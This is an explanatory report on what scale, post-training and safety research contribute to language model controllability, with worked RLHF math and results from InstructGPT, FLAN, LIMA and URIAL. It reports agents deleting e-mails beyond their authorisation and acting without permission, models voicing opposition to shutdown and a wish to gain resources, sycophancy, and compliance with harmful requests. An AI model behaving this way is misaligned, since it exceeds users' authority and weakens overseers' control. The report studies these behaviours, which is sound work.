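# How much scale, commercial development and safety research each contribute to the controllability of AI models

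## What is being compared, and why the credit is hard to divide

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its controllability is how reliably it does what its developers and users intend. Models have become much easier to instruct since 2020, and people who follow the field disagree about why. Some credit scale, since developers have trained ever larger models on ever more text. Others credit commercial development, because a company with paying customers needs a model that responds usefully to them. Still others credit safety research, which was motivated by concern about AI systems that do not do what anyone wants.

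*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prints the outputs of two OpenAI models of the same design and size, GPT-3 and InstructGPT, side by side. InstructGPT is GPT-3 after further training on answers that people wrote and on people's judgements of the model's own answers. Given a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, none of them about a frog, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Asked about the purpose of a list in some computer code, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was not quite correct. The researchers chose these prompts to make the difference visible, and GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time, so the examples illustrate a tendency but give little evidence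 of how common it is.

GPT-3 was not malfunctioning. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model predicts how the text would continue if it came from a random web page. On the web, a writing assignment often appears in a list of similar assignments, and a question about code often appears in a quiz.

### How training produces the two models

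A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this adjustment takes. Most of it goes into a first stage, pretraining, in which the model's only task is to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining produces a base model, such as GPT-3.

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample requests. The developers train the model on these examples until the most likely continuation of a request is an answer to it. InstructGPT's developers used about 13,000 prompts and about 40 contractors for this step. They then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

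The stages use very different amounts of computation. Ouyang and colleagues report that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning of the same model took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a whole day. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), suggested that so small an addition can teach a model little that is new, and that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. If that is right, pretraining supplied the ability to write about a frog and post-training made the model use it on request, so it is not obvious which should get the credit for the story.

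### Three parts of controllability

Controllability here means that a model follows instructions, refuses what it should refuse, and stays within the scope that the user has authorised. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is about steerability, or how well a model's behaviour can be changed on request. It tests whether developers can steer a model's language features, sentiment and personality, and finds that control often weakens as the specification gets finer.

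A model can get better at one part of controllability and worse at another, as InstructGPT did. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but much more toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be toxic. A model that follows instructions more reliably also follows harmful ones more reliably, unless its developers separately train it to refuse them. OpenAI warned at the time that the new models might be easier to misuse. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) had already defined an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, a definition that contains the same conflict. When a user wants help with something harmful, the model cannot be fully helpful to the user and harmless to everyone else.

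Scope matters most for agents, which are models connected to tools such as e-mail or a file system. Suppose a user asks an agent which messages in an inbox could be deleted. The agent draws up a good list but also deletes a few promotional e-mails. It has done the task and harmed nothing of value, but nobody authorised it to delete anything. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 286 tasks built around this kind of overstepping, using 24 combinations of model, reasoning effort and surrounding software. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

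The tasks were developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped, so that figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use. The share of tasks a configuration completed did not correlate with how often it overstepped. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 each completed about 95% of the tasks, but in the same software and at the same high reasoning effort, Sol overstepped in 10.5% of runs and GLM in 26.6%.

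A common way to score safety, which gives one mark for refusing a malicious request and another for complying with a harmless one, would miss all of this. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, point out that two agents can complete the same harmless task, one with access to a single folder and the other with access to the whole account, and get identical marks. They would score competence, restraint and resistance to hostile control separately. Their point about measurement is hard to dispute, because it follows from how the score is defined. They also make the much stronger claim that training cannot instil restraint at all, because the model never sees what authority the user granted. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, gives some reason to doubt this. It reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better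 than its predecessor, and attributes its better alignment partly to changes in training.

The successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, went the other way, and OpenAI shelved it in September 2026 after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, but it would also continue without asking permission and use outside tools when that could be unsafe. A plausible reason is that training a model to get past obstacles may also lead it to treat the user's limits as obstacles. The evidence is thin, though. The press accounts rely on one Wall Street Journal report and give no test figures, and OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

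A better-aligned model can still be harder to control. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says the model appears to be the best-aligned the company had released, but that its skill in software and cybersecurity makes it more capable of working around restrictions.

### Scale, commercial development and safety research

Scale means the parameters, data and computing power that go into training a model. Commercial development is work done to turn a model into a product that customers will use and pay for. Safety research is work done mainly to make models behave as intended or to prevent harm.

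These definitions differ in kind, which causes much of the confusion. Scale is a property of a training run, so an experimenter can vary it and measure the effect. Commercial development and safety research are defined by people's purposes, which are not part of the model, and a single training method can serve both.

InstructGPT, the obvious example, was both safety research and commercial development. It was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team and used methods from several years of alignment research, and OpenAI described it as the first application of that research to its product. On the commercial side, GPT-3 was the best-known model behind what Fortune (2022) called OpenAI's "sole commercial product", and users could find it very difficult to get the text they wanted from it. Most of InstructGPT's training prompts came from customers, and it became customers' default model.

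Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge the overlap in a footnote. They note that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but distinguish their own work by its aim of advancing the alignment of general-purpose models, not just doing well on one company's use case. That may be a fair account of their motives, but it doesn't help classify the method, because the same data and training steps would have produced the same model whatever the motive.

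### Three questions that need different evidence

Much of the argument over credit comes from running three questions together.

Experiments can show which part of training changed a model's behaviour. A researcher trains models that differ in one respect and compares them. GPT-3 and InstructGPT make a good comparison because they share an architecture and differ only in post-training. Two successive commercial releases make a poor comparison because many things change at once. OpenAI says its alignment improvements in GPT-6 Astra range from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, and Astra is also more capable than the model before it. An outsider therefore cannot tell from Astra's better scores on alignment tests which change was responsible, and may not be able to tell how much of the gain is specific to safety, since many safety scores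 rise with general capability.

Who developed that part, and why, is a historical question. The evidence is author lists, earlier papers, company statements and funding records. The answer is unusually well documented for InstructGPT.

Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so the best available evidence is parallel work by others. When OpenAI published InstructGPT, other researchers had already fine-tuned models to follow instructions, using collections of academic language tasks called FLAN and T0, so models that followed instructions in some fashion would have existed without it. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on both collections, and the resulting models did slightly worse on customers' prompts than the one from their own supervised fine-tuning. This suggests that the customers' prompts and the contractors' answers added something that the academic tasks lacked,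 but another company might soon have gathered the same kind of data.

The answers can differ widely. A method developed entirely by safety researchers might account for most of a change in behaviour, yet their work might have made little difference to the course of events if a product team elsewhere was six months behind with the same idea.

### Dividing a joint effect

Suppose we ask only about causes and can run an ideal experiment, in which a small base model and a large one receive the same post-training. The figures below are invented.

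| Share of instructions obeyed (invented figures) | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 20% | 50% |
| Large model | 35% | 90% |

From the small untrained model to the large trained one, the gain is 70 points. Making the model larger, without post-training, adds 15. Post-training the small model adds 30. That makes 45, and the other 25 points appear only when size and training come together. This remainder is the interaction:

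90 − 35 − 50 + 20 = 25

Such an interaction is plausible, because training can get a model to attempt every request, but a more able model will succeed more often. Askell and colleagues found something similar in models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Simple interventions, such as a long prompt of sample conversations, helped more as the models grew.

The two sides can dispute which factor gets credit for the interaction. Someone who favours training can start from the large base model and credit training with the rise from 35% to 90%, which is 55 points. Someone who favours scale can start from the small trained model and credit scale with the rise from 50% to 90%, which is 40 points. Both subtractions are correct, but they add up to 95 points when the total rise is 70, because both include the interaction. The factor counted last is credited with the whole interaction, so scale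 is worth 15 points if counted first and 40 if counted last, and training is worth 30 or 55.

One way to divide the credit is to average each factor's contribution over the two orders. This average is called the Shapley value and comes from cooperative game theory. Scale gets (15 + 40) / 2 = 27.5 points and training gets (30 + 55) / 2 = 42.5, which add up to 70. With two factors, this method splits the interaction equally between them.

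Researchers have used this method on real data. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) applies it because the contributions in the paper's nonlinear model of progress do not simply add up. It puts computing power's share of the improvement in image classifiers mostly between 30% and 55%. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) applies the same method to text prediction and tentatively finds that growth in computing power has mattered more than better algorithms since 2014. Both papers are about capability and do not address control.

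The averaged split is still a convention. No experiment could refute a proposal to give the entire interaction to training, because every number in the table would stay the same. The Shapley rule follows from certain fairness conditions, for instance that the shares add up to the total and that a factor which never changes anything gets nothing. These conditions are reasonable, but they concern how to divide credit and don't come from facts about language models.

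The result also depends on how one counts the factors. Suppose post-training has two stages, and neither has any effect without the other. The models and all four figures in the table stay the same, but there are now three factors and six possible orders. In four of those orders, scale is added before post-training is complete and is credited with only 15 points. Its average credit falls from 27.5 points to 23.3.

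The choice of starting point also matters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) shows that when an innovation helps more at larger scale, the measured rate of progress depends entirely on the reference model and can look like anything from zero to unlimited. Similarly, the shares for control would change if the table used a smaller "small model" that post-training could barely improve.

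It is therefore safer to check which cells of the table a study measured. The best-known result about InstructGPT is that people preferred the outputs of its post-trained 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which had no post-training. So, for these users' requests, post-training a small model improved its outputs more than making it over a hundred times larger. This comparison alone cannot show how much the same post-training adds to a large model, or how strongly scale and post-training interact.

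## What larger models gain and lose before safety training

Users can steer even a base model by writing a prompt whose most likely continuation is the text they want. If a prompt has three English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then a fourth English sentence, the most likely next line is in French. The user has in effect told the model to translate, even though the model is only continuing the text. Researchers call this in-context learning because the prompt changes the model's output while its parameters stay the same.

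A user can also describe the task without giving examples. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) points out that GPT-3 does much worse this way on tasks such as reading comprehension, perhaps because an instruction alone is unlike most of its training text. Performance improves substantially with model size, with or without examples, so scale alone produces some steerability. But scale doesn't determine which pattern in the prompt the model will continue, as GPT-3's response to the frog request showed.

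### One prompt, seven model sizes

Askell and colleagues measured how well a prompt alone can make a base model act like a helpful assistant. Two of the researchers wrote 14 fictional conversations, totalling 4,600 words, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. They wrote quickly, before they had any tests to optimise for. The team then used this text to prompt models with 13 million, 42 million, 197 million, 810 million, 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. Every model had the same pretraining on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models differed in size but not in the amount of training text.

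The main test had about 200 items, with roughly fifty each for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness and the rest in a mixed category. Each item pairs a better response with a worse one, and the model is right if it scores the better one higher. The score for a response *a* to a query *q* is

log [ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

which measures how much more probable the query makes the response. Raw probability would be a poor guide when one response is much longer than the other.

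Larger models did somewhat better even without the prompt. That is not strong evidence about alignment, because the researchers did not try to separate alignment from general ability. The prompt raised scores and made them improve faster with size. Scores rose even on the harm items, although none of the prompt's 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing anything. The models scored best on honesty, which the researchers found "a bit ironic", since they made things up in conversation. The researchers suspect that their honesty items mostly measure capability.

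The toxicity results are easier to interpret. Askell and colleagues had the models continue 1,000 openings, half of them labelled toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic detector. Without the prompt, toxicity rose steadily with model size. The prompt reduced it, and on toxic openings the reduction grew with size. Larger base models were therefore more toxic by default but easier to steer away from toxicity.

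The prompt also made the smaller models write noticeably worse code on two sets of programming problems, presumably because the conversations in it confused them, while the 13-billion- and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better code with it. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of every size. The prompt therefore did little harm to large models on either kind of test, but only the programming results suggest that the harm disappears with size.

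In about 6,000 comparisons, people who chatted with the prompted models tended to prefer the larger ones. Ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of size from 197 million to 13 billion parameters, then barely moved. The researchers attribute the plateau to hurried contractors rather than to the models. They left out completely unprompted models, which did not keep to the format of a conversation, so the ratings can't show how much the prompt adds at each size.

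### Training on instructions at five sizes

Wei and colleagues at Google trained models on instructions instead of prompting them. They rewrote the examples in 62 existing datasets, for tasks such as translation and sentiment classification, as instructions in ordinary English and used them to train a model called FLAN. To test whether FLAN had learned to follow instructions in general, they grouped the datasets by type of task and tested it on types they had left out of training.

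Instruction training worsened performance on the unseen types of task in models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, but substantially improved it in models with 68 billion and 137 billion. Results from only the smaller models or only the larger ones would therefore have been misleading about how instruction training affects generalisation.

Wei and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that learning roughly 40 tasks may use up a small model's entire capacity, while a large one has room left to learn how instructions work. To check whether the instructions themselves matter, they fine-tuned models on the same tasks with the instructions removed or replaced by just the dataset's name. Both versions did substantially worse on unseen tasks than the model trained with instructions. Instruction training also added little where an instruction would be redundant. On seven tasks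 that mostly amount to completing a sentence, their instruction-trained model, FLAN, beat its base model on only three.

FLAN's result is compatible with people's preference for a small InstructGPT over the full-sized GPT-3, because a small model can learn to handle familiar requests without learning to generalise. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on the kind of customer request it had been trained on, while Wei and colleagues tested FLAN on types of task it had not been trained on.

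A small modern model can gain a great deal from post-training on tasks its developers prepared it for, so 8 billion parameters should not be treated as a fixed threshold. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-training raised the best score obtained from SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8% on school mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following instructions. These gains don't overturn the FLAN result, because SmolLM3's post-training included training data for both tests.

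### The claim that post-training only selects

If a few conversations in a prompt can turn a base model into a passable assistant, post-training may add little beyond what a prompt can do. Askell and colleagues showed how close the two can be with a method they call context distillation, which trains a new model to behave as if the prompt were always there. The training minimises

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

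Here p₀(X | C) is the probability that the original model gives to text X after prompt C, and p_θ(X) is the probability that the new model gives to X with no prompt. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. The distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones on many of the tests, although contractors preferred the prompted models in about 53% of comparisons.

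Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, called the general claim the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for alignment. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They selected 750 of the examples from online forums, other community sites and existing datasets, and the rest were written by hand.

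People then compared the model's answers with those of commercial models on 300 prompts. They judged its answers as good or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained with RLHF, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answers in the other 57%. The experiment shows that a strong base model needs few examples to become a usable assistant, but not how much of that depends on scale, because the comparison with commercial models used only one size of base model.

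The safety results were weaker. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples involved a toxic or malicious request. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tested LIMA-style tuning on Llama 2, a family of Meta models from 2023, and got a worse result. On direct harmful questions, the tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter base model's harmfulness score from 3.84 to 4.63, while Meta's chat version scored 1.00. Teaching a model the format of a helpful answer apparently made it more helpful with harmful questions too.

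### Replacing the training with a prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for direct evidence of what post-training changes by comparing a chat model with its base model. They had the chat model write an answer, then gave the base model the same text up to each token and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic, such as "However" or "Thank", or belonged to refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the two models agreed on the word "Chihuahua".

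This is good evidence that the facts in an answer come from pretraining. It is much weaker evidence that post-training changes little, because the base model is given the chat model's answer so far before predicting each next token. A base model that would never have begun with "Sorry, I cannot" can easily continue a sentence that begins that way. When someone makes a harmful request, those first few words may determine the rest of the answer, even though they are a tiny share of the tokens in a long one.

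Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem because the base model writes the whole answer. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a good assistant and three sample answers in the prompt, about 1,000 tokens altogether. OpenAI models then marked the answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. The averages for Llama 2 fill in the kind of table that a division of credit needs:

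| Average score, 1 to 5 | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 2.90 | 3.33 |
| Base model, URIAL prompt | 4.33 | 4.74 |
| Meta's chat version | 4.47 | 4.67 |

With a plain prompt, the tenfold increase in size adds 0.43 points. The URIAL prompt adds 1.43 to the small model and 1.41 to the large one, so its effect barely depends on model size. On safety alone, the larger model does no better than the smaller one with a plain prompt (1.50 against 1.57), but URIAL raises the larger model to 4.96 and the smaller to 4.29. Part of the difference between the two patterns may come from the rating scale, which stops at 5 and leaves good models little room to improve.

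At 70 billion parameters the prompted base model even beats the chat version. Lin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and RLHF may matter less than previously thought when the base model is strong. They don't recommend dropping them everywhere, because they expect that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need training. The scores should be read with some caution, because the sample answers copy ChatGPT's list-heavy style and OpenAI's models did the marking. The marking agreed with human judgements 87.8% of the time, which limits the problem, but people and models may both favour that style.

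Later results were less favourable. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) compared more models on MT-Bench, a conversation test that had supplied only 8% of Lin and colleagues' questions. Base models with the URIAL prompt came close to their developers' instruction-tuned versions on the opening question of a conversation, but matched them in only two cases, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B, both of which were in the original study. The paper also found that adjusting how tokens are drawn from a base model's probabilities can get it to follow instructions without a special prompt.

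### Abilities that post-training does seem to add

The hypothesis fits mathematics and reasoning less well than style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples and found that performance kept rising as a power law, much as it does with more pretraining. They also found that suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

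Chen and colleagues tried to measure the superficial part directly. A language model processes its input through many layers into a list of numbers, h, and a final matrix W turns h into a score for each possible next token:

scores = W × h

Researchers froze everything except W and trained W to imitate the chat version of the model. This can change which words the model prefers, but not its earlier processing. In Llama 2, training W reproduced all of the chat version's improvement on toxicity and harmful questions, 78% of its improvement in truthfulness and 58% of its improvement in mathematics.

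In one problem, a customer buys three kinds of pastry for \$204, \$160 and \$330, and the model has to find the total. The base model added up the wrong numbers. With its final layer adjusted, it set out the steps in the chat version's style but gave the total as \$894. The chat version gave the correct total, \$694. The adjusted model had learned the layout of a worked solution but still could not add reliably.

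Newer reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, may widen this gap. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what alignment changes is style, but argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than the work on LIMA and URIAL suggests.

Some of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne and colleagues replace them with a length. They define the complexity of a task T, at a required performance δ and with access to a model θ, as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that performance using the model:

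C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program may contain a prompt, fine-tuning examples or parameter changes, all of which count towards its length in bits. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

The tests used SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3, all with public training data. The base models solved 2.6% to 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes brought it to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

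Size and pretraining determined how well a model could perform with a short program. The best program for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 solved 1.1% of the problems when starting from random parameters and 67.6% when starting from the pretrained model. Reaching a pretrained model's best performance could still take a long program, up to 6.2 gigabytes for SmolLM3 on mathematics. Post-training raised the maximum somewhat and made it reachable with a much shorter program, as any length beyond about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference.

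This answers some of the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues showed that a few examples don't bring a model to its maximum, but that is consistent with the redefined hypothesis. The final-layer method of Chen and colleagues is an inefficient way to adapt a model, so its failure at mathematics doesn't prove that the missing part is large. Still, the measurements give only upper limits, because a shorter program may always exist. The post-training data also included material for the mathematics and instruction tests, which may explain part of the effect.

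The measure covers the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, which is the more important limit when dividing credit. Working out what to put in a 545-byte addition can take years of research. The developers of post-training could therefore deserve a lot of the credit for the result even if post-training adds little information.

Some "base" models may also have already seen the kind of data used in post-training. Readers of *base llms refuse too*, a LessWrong post about base models that refuse harmful requests, questioned whether those models had learned only from ordinary web text. One pointed out that the pretraining data for Qwen2, a Chinese model family, included instruction data. If pretraining includes examples of helpful answers, the base model will seem to follow instructions without having been taught to, and comparing it with its chat version will understate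 what such examples contribute. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reduce this risk by using models with public training data and, for most of their experiments, versions from the end of the first stage of training.

### What got worse with size

A model that gets better at predicting human text also gets better at predicting human mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested this with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because they hold a false belief. The largest models were generally the least truthful. A small model may give an irrelevant answer to a question about a popular myth, while a larger one is more likely to repeat the myth.

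Askell and colleagues note, however, that the test's designers built it so that larger models would do worse, so the trend can't show how scale affects truthfulness in general. They also found that their distilled prompt slightly improved the largest models' scores. Adding sample questions from the test to the prompt improved them much more, which they took as a sign that the problem was not especially hard to fix.

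The pattern reappears in Llama 2, two years later. In Chen and colleagues' results, the 7-billion-parameter base model gave answers that were both true and informative to 34% of the TruthfulQA questions, and the 13-billion-parameter model to only 23%. After Meta's chat training, the smaller model scored 68% and the larger one 71%, so the larger model improved by 14 points more. The larger base model was also more toxic and more harmful than the smaller one, but after chat training both got the best possible scores on those tests. Two sizes from one model family can only illustrate the pattern, but these results agree with what Askell and colleagues saw when they added their prompt.

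Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022) looked for other trends of this kind in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, using language models to write most of the test questions. One set measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear instead of what is correct. The user gives personal details, such as political leanings, and then asks for the model's opinion. Larger models more often gave the answer such a user would probably favour. Base models did this too, so RLHF did not create the tendency, but it did not remove it either. For a base model this is ordinary prediction, since a person's description of themselves is a good clue to the opinions that will appear later in the text.

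In the study, models with more RLHF more often said they would not want to be shut down, so this change came with the training method and not only with scale. Larger models also more often stated goals such as acquiring resources and keeping their present aims. These were answers to questions, and Perez and colleagues noted that stating such a goal is not dangerous in itself, though it may suggest how a model would act.

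All of these trends come from models released between 2019 and 2023. They are hard to check on the leading models of 2026 because companies seldom publish those models' sizes or release their base versions. Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 would allow the comparison, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested them on mathematics, translation, logical inference and following instructions, not on truthfulness or sycophancy.

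## Training on human feedback: how it works and what it adds at a fixed size

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's own answers, and further training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely. The comparisons add information about which answers the model already tends to write and which of them people dislike. A prompt or a set of sample answers can show the model what a good answer looks like, but it lacks this information. RLHF also uses people's time well, because most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one.

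### How preferences become a training signal

InstructGPT is the best-documented example. Ouyang and colleagues took a procedure OpenAI researchers had already used for summarising text and applied it to the whole range of tasks customers gave GPT-3. The procedure starts with supervised fine-tuning on sample answers written by contractors. Models then generate four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a contractor ranks each set from best to worst. Ranking K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine answers yield 36.

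The comparisons train a reward model. To build it, the researchers replaced the last layer of a 6-billion-parameter language model, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and an answer instead of a score for every possible next token. Training then minimises

loss(θ) = −[1 / C(K, 2)] × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]

θ is the reward model's parameters, x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred and y_l is the one the labeller rejected. The reward model gives answer y the score r_θ(x, y), and the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between two scores into a probability. E is the average over the dataset of comparisons. C(K, 2) = K(K − 1)/2 is the number of pairs from a prompt with K ranked answers, and dividing by it keeps prompts with many ranked answers from dominating.

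Suppose the reward model scores one answer at 1.2 and another at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first answer 69% of the time. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeller prefers the second answer, the loss is −log 0.31, or 1.17, and training changes the two scores more than twice as strongly as it would have after a correct prediction. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, because the loss depends only on the difference between scores.

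The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, which researchers in this field call the policy, receives a customer's prompt and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that it will write high-scoring answers more often. Training maximises

objective(φ) = E[ r_θ(x, y) − β log( π_φ(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π_φ(x′) ]

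φ stands for the policy's parameters. π_φ(y | x) is the probability that the policy now gives to answer y after prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the probability that the supervised model gave it. The logarithm of their ratio measures how far the policy has drifted on that answer, and its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. β sets the price of drifting. In the last term, x′ is a piece of the original pretraining text, and γ sets how hard training works to keep the policy good at predicting such text. Ouyang and colleagues added that term because their first RLHF models had become worse at some standard language tests.

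They set β at 0.02, which keeps the penalty small. If training makes an answer 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm of the ratio is about 10 and the penalty is 0.2. A policy that moves from the answer scored 0.4 to the one scored 1.2 gains 0.8 in reward, so its net gain is still 0.6. They include the penalty because the reward model learned from answers close to those of the supervised model, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves away from them.

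### What each stage added to GPT-3

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT models with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, using the same 6-billion-parameter reward model for all three. This makes InstructGPT the main early test that varied both size and training. Labellers significantly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at every size. They also preferred the smallest InstructGPT to the largest GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for that prompt, and they used the one that scored highest on the reward model.

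| 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT against | Share of comparisons InstructGPT won |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with the best prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning only | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% |

All five opponents have 175 billion parameters, so extra size can't explain any of these wins. The 71% win rate against prompted GPT-3 is the fairest measure of what training adds, because an experienced user of a base model would have written a prompt. The versions trained on FLAN and T0 also lost to the supervised model, winning about 30% and 27% of comparisons.

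From worst to best, labellers ranked plain GPT-3, prompted GPT-3, the supervised model, and the models with reinforcement learning. The 73% win rate is the most direct measure of what reinforcement learning added, since 50% would mean no gain. Subtracting rows of the table does not give the gain from supervised fine-tuning, because win rates do not add up along a scale. InstructGPT won about as often against the supervised model as against prompted GPT-3, although labellers put the supervised model clearly ahead of the prompted one.

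The 73% also reflects two changes at once. The reinforcement learning stage used a different training method, and it drew on human judgements of answers to 33,000 prompts that the supervised model never learned from directly. Ouyang and colleagues did not test whether spending the same labelling effort on writing more sample answers would have closed the gap. They also did not apply reinforcement learning to a base model that had not been trained on sample answers, so the experiment measures only what reinforcement learning adds after supervised training.

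Some of the gains were in control as this report defines it. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 and attempted the wrong task less often. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, the test built around popular misconceptions.

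The results barely changed when Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. They did this because most of the original prompts came from customers already using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have favoured the trained models. Labellers who had produced none of the training data also preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

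The more serious limit is that "preferred by labellers" covers many easy requests, on which a small model has enough ability to give a decent answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested something narrower, the removal of offensive words from a sentence on request, and found almost the reverse:

| Success at removing the words | About 350 million parameters | About 1.3 billion | About 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
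|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.0% | 1.1% | 8.7% | 38.5% |
| InstructGPT | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.4% | 35.6% |

Here performance depended almost entirely on size. The small InstructGPT scored 2.5%, compared with 38.5% for the full-sized GPT-3, even though labellers preferred the smaller model. At 175 billion parameters, the feedback-trained model scored slightly lower than GPT-3, but the difference could be due to chance. Feedback training made models attempt what people asked, but only a larger model helped when the request was hard to carry out exactly.

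### What the labellers judged

The labellers ranked answers to prompts written by customers, guessing what each customer wanted from the prompt alone, without its context. OpenAI had picked them partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers, who also wrote their instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Over 96% of the training data was in English. Most comparisons were made by just one labeller each, although two labellers given the same pair agreed only about 73% of the time. The reward model predicted the preferences of the labellers it had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 70%.

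For InstructGPT's training data, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness first when it conflicted with harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. They had also asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but dropped the question because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text. As a result, training did little to teach the model to refuse, and it usually followed harmful instructions too.

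The feedback signal also did not measure whether the model stayed within an authorised scope. Each training episode consisted of one prompt and one answer. The model had no files to delete and no permissions to exceed, so labellers could not have marked it down for overstepping.

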